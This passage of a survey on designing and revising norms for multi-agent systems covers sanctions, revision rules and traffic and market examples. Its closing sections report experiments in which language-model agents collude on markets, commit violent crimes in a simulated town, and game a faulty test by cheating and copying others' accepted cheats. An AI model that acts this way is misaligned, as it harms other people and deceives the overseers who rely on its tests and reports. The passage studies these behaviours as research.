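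None of these rules guarantees the objective, because a car may still drive at 10 km/h. Relaxing a norm can stop it from blocking the objective, but the designer would need to set a minimum speed to make every car finish in time. The paper also suggests cutting the fine to €5, so that more drivers ignore the limit.

One way to strengthen a rule is to apply it in more places. Suppose a 50 km/h limit on a road is meant to keep a neighbourhood quiet, but drivers accelerate noisily as soon as they leave that road. Extending the limit to the surrounding area would remove the noise.

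The paper also treats ending a rule earlier as relaxing it. This is correct for a prohibition, or for a duty to keep doing something, such as staying below 50 km/h. But if the duty is to do something *by* a deadline, an earlier deadline makes it stricter. When a farmer has to pay sooner, some payments that would have been on time are late.

Alterations are the hardest to judge in advance. In the paper's example, a norm gives one direction priority when two cars arrive at opposite ends of a narrow stretch of road. This works while traffic is light, but when traffic from that direction gets heavy, the queue at the other end grows too long. Reversing the priority is an alteration, and it may only move the queue. A norm with memory that let the two directions take turns might solve the problem, and a designer could have written it before the road opened. So a norm may need revision because it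 lacked memory, even if nothing unforeseeable happened.

The paper proposes a supervisor that makes these choices while the system runs. One component records whether agents obey or violate each norm and under what conditions, such as the time of day. Another compares these records with how well the system is meeting its objectives and decides whether to revise a norm. The paper does not test this design.

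### Rules from labelled records

A supervisor also needs a way to get from records to a new rule. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* starts from recorded sequences of states, each with a label for whether the objective was met. The task is to find a conditional norm that every bad sequence violates and no good sequence does. Suppose the records contain four trips:

- fast, school zone: accident
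- fast, slow, school zone: no accident
- slow, school zone: no accident
- fast: no accident

One prohibition that separates them has the condition "fast", the forbidden state "school zone" and the deadline "slow". Under it, a driver who has been going fast may not enter the school zone before slowing down.

To find such a prohibition, a computer has to choose which of the recorded states belong to the condition, which to the prohibition and which to the deadline. Ten different states allow 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prohibition exists is NP-complete, and that the same is true for an obligation or a set of norms of limited size.

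The proof again translates 3-SAT. The records force a state *s* to trigger the prohibition and a state *t* to violate it. Each variable has two other states, one for "true" and one for "false", and the records force exactly one of them to count as a deadline. For the clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*", one good sequence starts with *s*, passes through the states for "*x* true", "*y* true" and "*z* false", and ends with *t*. This sequence complies only if at least one of those three states is a deadline, which means the chosen values satisfy the clause.

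If people already accept a norm, the designer may prefer to change it as little as possible. The designer can measure a change by counting the alternatives it adds to or removes from the norm's three formulas. For instance, replacing the condition "fast" with "fast or overtaking" adds one alternative. Deciding whether some revision up to a given size fits the records is also NP-complete.

Unlike the methods that work before the system starts, this method doesn't need a model of the agents. But a rule can separate the records without addressing the cause of the accidents. If all recorded accidents happened at night, and only the drivers at night had their headlights on, a ban on headlights would fit the data perfectly. The records also show how agents behaved under the old norm, and the agents may behave differently under the new one.

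### A new rule after each conflict

A regulator can also create rules one at a time as problems appear. Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a regulator for systems where other people write the agents and the population changes. It doesn't know in advance how the agents behave, and they don't have to help it. It works in a cycle:

1. Watch the agents and detect conflicts, such as collisions between cars.
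2. Use experience of earlier conflicts to guess what caused this one, and create a norm against it.
3. Evaluate how well each norm performs.
4. Refine the set of norms accordingly.

At the crossing of two narrow roads, the first crash might lead the regulator to adopt the give-way-to-the-right rule. If four vehicles then got stuck, the regulator could improve the rule only if it also counted that as a conflict. So someone still has to define in advance what counts as a conflict, even without having to foresee how conflicts arise.

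Morales developed five versions of this method. The basic one aims only to prevent conflicts. Two others also keep the set of norms compact by merging specific rules into general ones, so that "give way to cars on your right" and "give way to buses on your right" might become a rule about all vehicles. One generalises conservatively, while the other generalises optimistically and has to correct rules that turn out too general. A fourth version also preserves as much of the agents' freedom as possible. The fifth lets the designer choose how much evidence the regulator needs before it adopts a norm. A regulator that needs little evidence reacts quickly but may adopt unnecessary rules.

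In the traffic tests, these methods produced sets of norms that prevented collisions between cars. Morales also tested them in an online community. There, users' complaints about inappropriate content took the place of collisions, and the regulator acted once enough users agreed.

The drawback is that the regulator needs conflicts to learn from. A few unpleasant posts may be acceptable if they lead to a good rule, but a few car crashes are not. A designer could let the regulator learn in a simulator first, but the simulator would contain only the situations its programmers thought of.

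### Learning which actions to forbid

The regulator can also be a learning agent. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues give the example of a stock market where trading programs place most of the orders. The market's operator wants stable prices, but doesn't know the programs' goals or strategies. The programs can also adapt to and exploit any fixed set of rules.

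In this model, a component called the *governance* chooses a non-empty set of allowed actions for each agent at each step, based on the environment state and what that agent observes. The agents choose from their sets, the environment changes, and the governance receives a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how well the system is doing. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust its restrictions, and the agents may adjust their strategies too.

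In the model, the *degree of restriction* is the share of actions that the governance forbids, so forbidding two of an agent's five actions gives 0.4. The governance is not rewarded for leaving the agents any freedom. Yet in the experiments it usually allowed several actions, and the system did better than when the governance dictated every action or forbade nothing.

Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates the benefit of restrictions with Braess's paradox, in which closing a road makes everybody's journey faster. Suppose there are two routes between two towns. Each has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. A link that takes no time to cross lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid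 the wide ones. When the link is open, everybody takes it, because a narrow road is never slower than a wide one at these traffic levels. When it is closed, the drivers split evenly between the routes.

| Drivers | Journey with the link open | Journey with the link closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4,000 | 80 minutes | 65 minutes |

The best rule is to close the link whenever there are more than 3,000 drivers. A designer who knows the travel times can write this as a static norm. Learning is useful if nobody knows the travel times, or if they change after the designer has left.

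Oesterle reports that learned restrictions significantly increased the agents' total benefit compared with no restrictions. But the general problem of learning the best restrictions probably has no efficient solution, so the thesis develops methods for special cases.

The governance constantly revises its restrictions, but those it has learned at any moment form a static norm, because they depend only on the current state and observations, not on past events. In the market with one producer and two consumers, no static norm guarantees that both consumers get served. Retraining might change who gets the next item, but nothing in the model ensures that it will.

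Oesterle and colleagues also require, for fairness, that agents with the same observation get the same set of allowed actions. If two vehicles at a crossing observe the same thing, the governance can require both to go or both to wait, but it cannot make one go and the other wait. To treat them differently, it needs something that makes their observations differ, such as a traffic light that shows them different colours.

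### Letting the agents ask for changes

In all these methods, somebody other than the agents decides when a rule needs to change. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) lets the agents start the process, because they notice when a rule stops them from doing something reasonable. The paper cites two of Elinor Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions, that people should take part in making the rules and that the rules should suit local conditions.

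Each agent belongs to a *synthesiser*, a special agent that handles requests from its own group. A revision goes through five stages:

1. An agent reports what it tried to do, what happened, what it expected and why.
2. Its synthesiser rejects requests that a change of rules could not or should not resolve.
3. For other requests, a learning program looks for a revision that would make the agent's actions legal without creating conflicts with existing norms. It works from a record of at most seven states: the one in which the agent acted, and up to three before and three after.
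4. The other synthesisers vote. Each approves the revision if its own agents could then carry out the action successfully, and a majority is enough.
5. A final judge, called the Oracle, compares the revision with a list of changes it will not accept.

Morris-Martin and colleagues built a working version, in which agents always obey the norms, to show that the method is feasible. They say that revisions are acceptable to all the agents, but a majority vote does not ensure this. With five synthesisers, four vote on the fifth's proposal, which can pass by three to one even if it is useless to the objecting synthesiser's agents.

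The seven-state record is also too short for some rules with memory. If an agent's request fails because of something it did ten steps earlier, the record given to the learning program doesn't include the cause. The Oracle can reject only the kinds of change that somebody put on its list, so a harmful revision that nobody foresaw may get through.

### Plans and guarantees under changing rules

Morris-Martin and colleagues note that a set of norms needs stability to govern agents over time, but becomes partly or wholly irrelevant if it stays the same for too long. The value of stability follows from what a norm does for an agent's plans. As Shoham and Tennenholtz's definitions imply, a stricter law leaves fewer possible outcomes for each action that remains legal. Different revisions therefore upset plans in different ways:

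| Revision | Is an old plan still legal? | If so, does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| strengthening | not necessarily | yes |
| relaxation | yes | not necessarily |
| alteration | not necessarily | not necessarily |

Relaxing a rule can cause harm even though nobody loses an option. If the administrator of the crossing repeals the give-way rule, the westbound driver's plan to go at once is still legal but may now end in a crash.

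Revision also weakens the guarantees that a designer can give. A dynamic norm is a finite machine, so a computer can check before the system starts that every path meets the objective, but nobody can check norms that don't exist yet. As a precaution, the designer can check each new norm before it takes effect, starting from the system's current state. The starting state matters because a road can be safe whether everybody drives on the right or on the left, yet dangerous if the rule changes while two cars are approaching each other.

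Even this precaution is not enough for objectives without a deadline. Suppose the market's administrator replaces the turn-taking norm after every round with a new version that starts with consumer 1's turn. Each version would achieve *φ*₂ ("service inevitable") if it stayed in force. But the producer has to serve consumer 1 in every round, so consumer 2 never gets an item.

One remedy is to carry the memory over, so that each version starts with the turn where the last one left it. This works only if the old and new norms have the same kind of memory. A more general remedy is to bar the administrator from revising the norm again until the producer has met every request that was open at the last revision. A request made under one norm is then met either under that norm or under the next. This rule guarantees service even under norms nobody has thought of yet, as long as each would achieve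 *φ*₂ from the state in which it takes over.

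## What changes when agents can break the rules?

The turn-taking norm guarantees that both consumers get served because the producer cannot act out of turn. If the producer can break the norm, there is again a path on which it serves only consumer 1 forever, so *φ*₂ ("service inevitable") is false however much memory the norm has. Whether consumer 2 ever gets an item then depends on whether the producer has a reason to obey.

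### Prohibitions as costs

Huang and colleagues sketch a soft version of their norms, which they leave to future work. Instead of listing forbidden joint actions, the function *δ*ₙ gives every joint action a cost for each agent, which depends on the environment state and the normative state:

*δ*ₙ: *S* × *Q* × *Act* → *U*

Under a soft norm, agents can still take a destructive action, but its high cost discourages them. As with hard norms, a soft norm is static if it has only one normative state.

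Huang and colleagues note that the language for objectives would have to change as well. A CTL formula about all paths also covers the paths on which agents ignore every cost, so a soft norm can never make a false formula of this kind true. The objective should cover only the paths that agents have reason to choose. The usual way to identify these is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

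The designer therefore has to know something about what the agents want. A hard norm works on any producer, but a fine of 3 deters only a producer that gains less than 3 from the offence.

### A norm that benefits everyone but is not obeyed

Agents may have a reason to obey a norm even without fines. In *Normative System Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) let each agent decide before the system starts whether to comply with a proposed norm.

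In their example, two agents share one resource, and whoever holds it can keep it or hand it over at each step. Each agent ranks nine objectives from 0 to 8, and its utility is the rank of the highest objective that the system guarantees. With no norm, each agent is guaranteed only that getting the resource later will always remain possible, which has rank 4. A norm that forbids keeping the resource makes it change hands at every step, so each agent is certain to get it again and again, which has rank 6.

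If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 can keep the resource for as long as it likes and is sure to get it back after handing it over. This puts agent 2 at rank 7, while agent 1 stays at rank 4. The table shows each agent's gain over having no norm, with agent 1's gain first.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 does not | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

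Both agents are better off if both comply than if neither does. But when one complies, the other gains 3 by defecting and only 2 by complying. Mutual compliance is the only one of the four combinations that is not an equilibrium.

A computer can check in polynomial time whether compliance with a given norm is an equilibrium, but deciding whether any such norm exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. The utilities are only ranks, so they don't show how large a fine would have to be to change an agent's decision.

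### Stable laws for cautious agents

*On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) examines when compliance is rational for agents that judge each strategy by its worst outcome. A contractor might reason this way if its pay depends on how many tasks it can guarantee to complete.

The paper considers two agents and a payoff that the designer wants both to be able to secure. A law is *useful* if each agent has a legal strategy that guarantees this payoff as long as the other agent complies. A useful law is *stable* if it also meets two conditions:

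- No illegal strategy guarantees an agent more than its best legal one, as long as the other agent complies.
- All of an agent's legal strategies guarantee it the same payoff.

Suppose a passenger takes one train in the morning and one in the evening, and an inspector has time to check only one of them. The passenger's payoff comes first in the table.

| Passenger | Inspector checks the morning train | Inspector checks the evening train |
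|---|---|---|
| pays on both trains | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| dodges the morning fare | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| dodges the evening fare | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |

The designer wants the passenger and the inspector each to get a payoff of at least 2. A convention has to fix one strategy for each agent, so the passenger must pay and the inspector must always check the same train. The passenger then does better by dodging the fare on the other train, so no useful convention is stable.

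A law that forbids dodging but lets the inspector choose the train is stable, because paying guarantees the passenger a payoff of 2, while dodging either fare could bring 0. The conventions are not stable because they leave the inspector less freedom, which makes the inspector easier to predict. Tennenholtz proves that every encounter with a stable convention also has a stable law, but not the other way round. Some encounters have no stable law at all, and finding a stable law is intractable in general.

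The result depends on how cautious the agents are. A passenger who estimates that the inspector checks the morning train on more than two days in three expects more than 2 from dodging the evening fare, and so has a reason to break the law.

### Traffic norms that spread by imitation

Agents can also settle on norms by copying whatever works for others. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) look for norms that are *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once nearly everyone has adopted them, nobody does better with a different norm.

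In one simulation, cars drive on two crossing roads in a 7 by 7 grid and start without norms. When cars collide, the system records the situation and creates several norms for it. For two cars that meet at a junction, these are "never give way", "give way to the right", "give way to the left" and "always give way". The system assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars and measures how they fare. A car scores 1 if it moves on safely, 0.7 if it stops safely and 0 if it collides.

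Norms that do better than average then spread. If *F* is the share of cars with a norm, *f* is the norm's measured success and *θ* is the average success of all the norms, the share in the next round is

*F* + *F*(*f* − *θ*).

Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. In the paper's calculation, never giving way scores 0.25 and giving way to the right scores 0.6, so the average is 0.425. The share that gives way to the right therefore rises from 50% to 58.75% in one round.

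In 1,000 runs, the cars took an average of 54 rounds to settle. The system found 64 situations of four kinds:

| Situation | Norm the cars adopted |
|---|---|
| two cars meet and one has to stop | give way to the right in 49% of cases, to the left in 51% |
| two cars meet and both have to stop | always give way |
| a car follows another that might stop | stop in 90% of cases, go in 10% |
| a car is behind a traffic jam | stop |

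When one of two cars has to stop, it doesn't matter which side has priority as long as everybody agrees. If all the others give way to the right, a car that ignores the rule when it should stop will crash and get a reward of 0 instead of 0.7. When a car follows another, going is worth the risk if the chance of a collision is below 30%, because the expected reward is then higher than 0.7.

To test stability, Morales and colleagues started 100 more runs with all the cars following one of these sets of norms. In each of 400 rounds, they added cars that followed random alternatives. The original norms prevailed in every run.

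But the norms serve only the cars' own goals. When stopping safely earned 0, the same as a collision, the cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When it earned 1, the same as moving on, they always gave way and stood still forever. Morales and colleagues conclude that their method cannot yet produce norms for a goal the agents don't share, and propose adding sanctions to do this.

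### Leaving agents only one choice

A designer who can remove actions doesn't need the agents to share the goal. Perelli proved that a dynamic norm can always create an equilibrium with the outcome the designer wants, under three conditions:

- The norm can switch off any action of any agent at any step.
- The outcome is achievable, so at least one combination of the agents' strategies produces it.
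- The agents can use only strategies that comply with the norm.

The model also leaves nothing to chance, because the agents' actions fully determine the next state.

In the proof, the designer picks a path that has the desired outcome and consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. At each step, the norm disables every action except those that continue the path. Each agent then has only one strategy left, so no agent can gain by switching, and the path is an equilibrium. In the market, the producer could serve the two consumers alternately on this path. The norm needs memory to keep track of which step comes next.

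This equilibrium exists only because the norm dictates every action. The third condition also rules out disobedience. The theorem describes how self-interested agents choose among the actions a norm allows. It doesn't show that they would obey a norm they could break.

If the designer can switch off only some actions, a suitable norm may not exist, and deciding whether one exists is 2EXPTIME-complete. A designer may also want every equilibrium to produce the desired outcome, not just one. In Perelli's file-sharing network without a norm, both agents upload at every step in one equilibrium, which overloads the system, and take turns in another. The norm of alternating uploads removes every equilibrium that overloads the system.

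### Fines that depend on the past

If the designer can't remove actions and the agents don't share the designer's goal, the designer can only make offences expensive. Suppose consumer 1 pays the producer 3 for each item and consumer 2 pays only 1. The designer wants the producer to alternate between them, but the producer can serve either one. The table shows what the producer earns, after any fine, when both consumers are waiting.

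| Fine | Serving consumer 1 | Serving consumer 2 | The producer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | consumer 1 |
| 1 for serving consumer 1 | 2 | 1 | consumer 1 |
| 2 for serving consumer 1 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 3 for serving consumer 1 | 0 | 1 | consumer 2 |
| 3 for serving out of turn, when it is consumer 1's turn | 3 | −2 | consumer 1 |
| 3 for serving out of turn, when it is consumer 2's turn | 0 | 1 | consumer 2 |

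With a static fine, the producer faces the same choice in every round. A fine below 2 makes it always serve consumer 1, and a fine above 2 makes it always serve consumer 2. A fine of exactly 2 leaves it indifferent, so it may alternate, but it may also serve the same consumer forever. A fine for serving out of turn makes alternating the only best choice. This fine needs the same two normative states as the hard turn-taking norm, and the producer never has to pay it.

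Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, prove that dynamic schemes are strictly more powerful than static ones in a general model where a designer taxes agents' actions. A static scheme always charges the same tax for the same joint action in the same state. A dynamic scheme is a finite machine whose tax also depends on what has happened so far.

Fines for serving out of turn need memory because the rule itself does, but sanctions can need memory even when the rule is static. At the crossing, a camera can trigger an immediate fine when a driver ignores the give-way rule, and that fine depends only on the current state and action. Suppose instead that the offender may not cross for the next three steps. An offender waiting at the line looks just like an innocent driver, so a static norm would have to stop both or neither. The norm therefore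 needs memory of who committed the offence and how many steps of the penalty are left.

Penalties that grow with repetition need memory too. Suppose a driver gains 4 from each offence, the first offence brings only a warning, and each later one brings a fine of 10. A driver who breaks the rule once ends up with 4, but one who breaks it ten times loses 50 overall. A flat fine of 10 would also deter the repeat offender, but it would leave a driver who offended once 6 worse off. To fine only repeat offences, the norm has to record whether each driver has offended before, unless the environment state already includes this.

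In the model of Hyland and colleagues, no fine can make an agent give up its goal, because each agent puts its goal before any cost. For example, if the producer's goal is that consumer 2 never gets an item, it will pay whatever fine the designer sets.

The other limit is that agents in the model care about their average cost per step over an endless run, so a one-time fine has no effect, however large. To deter a single offence, the tax has to continue forever, which requires a norm that permanently records the offence.

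Sanctions also depend on detecting violations. The memory in Huang and colleagues' hard norms cannot record a violation that leads to the same environment state as a compliant action. The machines of Hyland and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the agents' actions directly, but a real designer may not be able to observe those actions.

### Language models under sanctions

Recent experiments test whether sanctions work on language-model agents, and the results are mixed. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of firms run by language models repeatedly decide how much of several goods to produce. Firms in this setting tend to divide the market between them, even if nobody tells them to collude. The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the prompt forbade collusion, and one with sanctions. In the third, a public graph listed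 the possible legal statuses, the transitions between them, the penalties and the ways to regain good standing. A firm's status affects what happens to the firm next, so the status is a normative state.

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% with sanctions, with 90 runs under each condition. The written ban alone did not reliably reduce it. The system never overrode the firms' decisions, so the sanctions worked by changing what the firms chose.

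*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares blocking crimes with punishing them afterwards, across four studies with 79 runs. Sanctions failed in its simulated town, where the residents, all run by a Grok model, could talk, work and vote, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. In an earlier version of the town, where reporting a crime had no effect, all ten Grok agents were dead within four days.

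In 18 runs, the system blocked all 341 attempted crimes. Punishment, by contrast, did not change the behaviour of the agents who received it. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and later attacked those who had reported it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute this agent's role partly to its prompt, so it may resemble the agents that pursue their goals whatever the penalty. The firms in the market experiment sought profit, which a fine reduces directly. This difference in goals could explain the different results, but the experiments also differ in their models, sanctions and many other respects. Hyland-Wood and colleagues disclose that they designed parts of the system that blocked the crimes.

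Their study also shows that recording actions has no effect on crime unless the record is used. Signing and recording every action, without any enforcement, left crime unchanged. When victims could use the record to prove a crime from anywhere in town, 92% of reports succeeded, compared with 42% when they had to rely on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four out of five pairs of runs.

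The outcome also depends on who keeps the record. When one of three organisations ran the central system and cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. With a shared record that every organisation checked for itself, the same attempts led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

In other experiments, the agents have to do any punishing themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which agents choose each round between a group whose members can sanction one another and a group without sanctions, and can then contribute to a common pool. A punishment token takes 3 tokens from its target, but the punisher also gives something up to use it, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. *PAVE* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment of this kind, models trained to reason chose the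 group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated.

Agents may also punish those who cooperate or who punish cheating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. At some sizes, agents who had contributed more were punished more. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues with agents prompted to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those who punished cheating were punished for it.

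### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent also learns how much a rule matters from what happens to others who break it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An agent could submit a correct solution that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

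In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic label showed "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. The following figures come from different experiments, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| only honest work by teammates | 4% |
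| a teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed this and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

Some agents copied a cheat even after it was rejected or the cheater was penalised. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. When the labels were automatic, most agents copied even a rejected cheat.

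There are two likely reasons. Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission, and they often cited it when explaining their choice. But the record also showed them code that passed a test no correct solution could pass, and labeling that code "rejected" does not remove the information. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

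The label was a kind of normative memory, but it recorded an offence as a success because the automatic check registered only that the code had passed the tests, not how. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it also passes hidden tests.

A single accepted cheat raised the share that cheated from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

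Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings that named the faulty test, that share reached only 12%.

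The timing of a warning also matters. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted that cheat.
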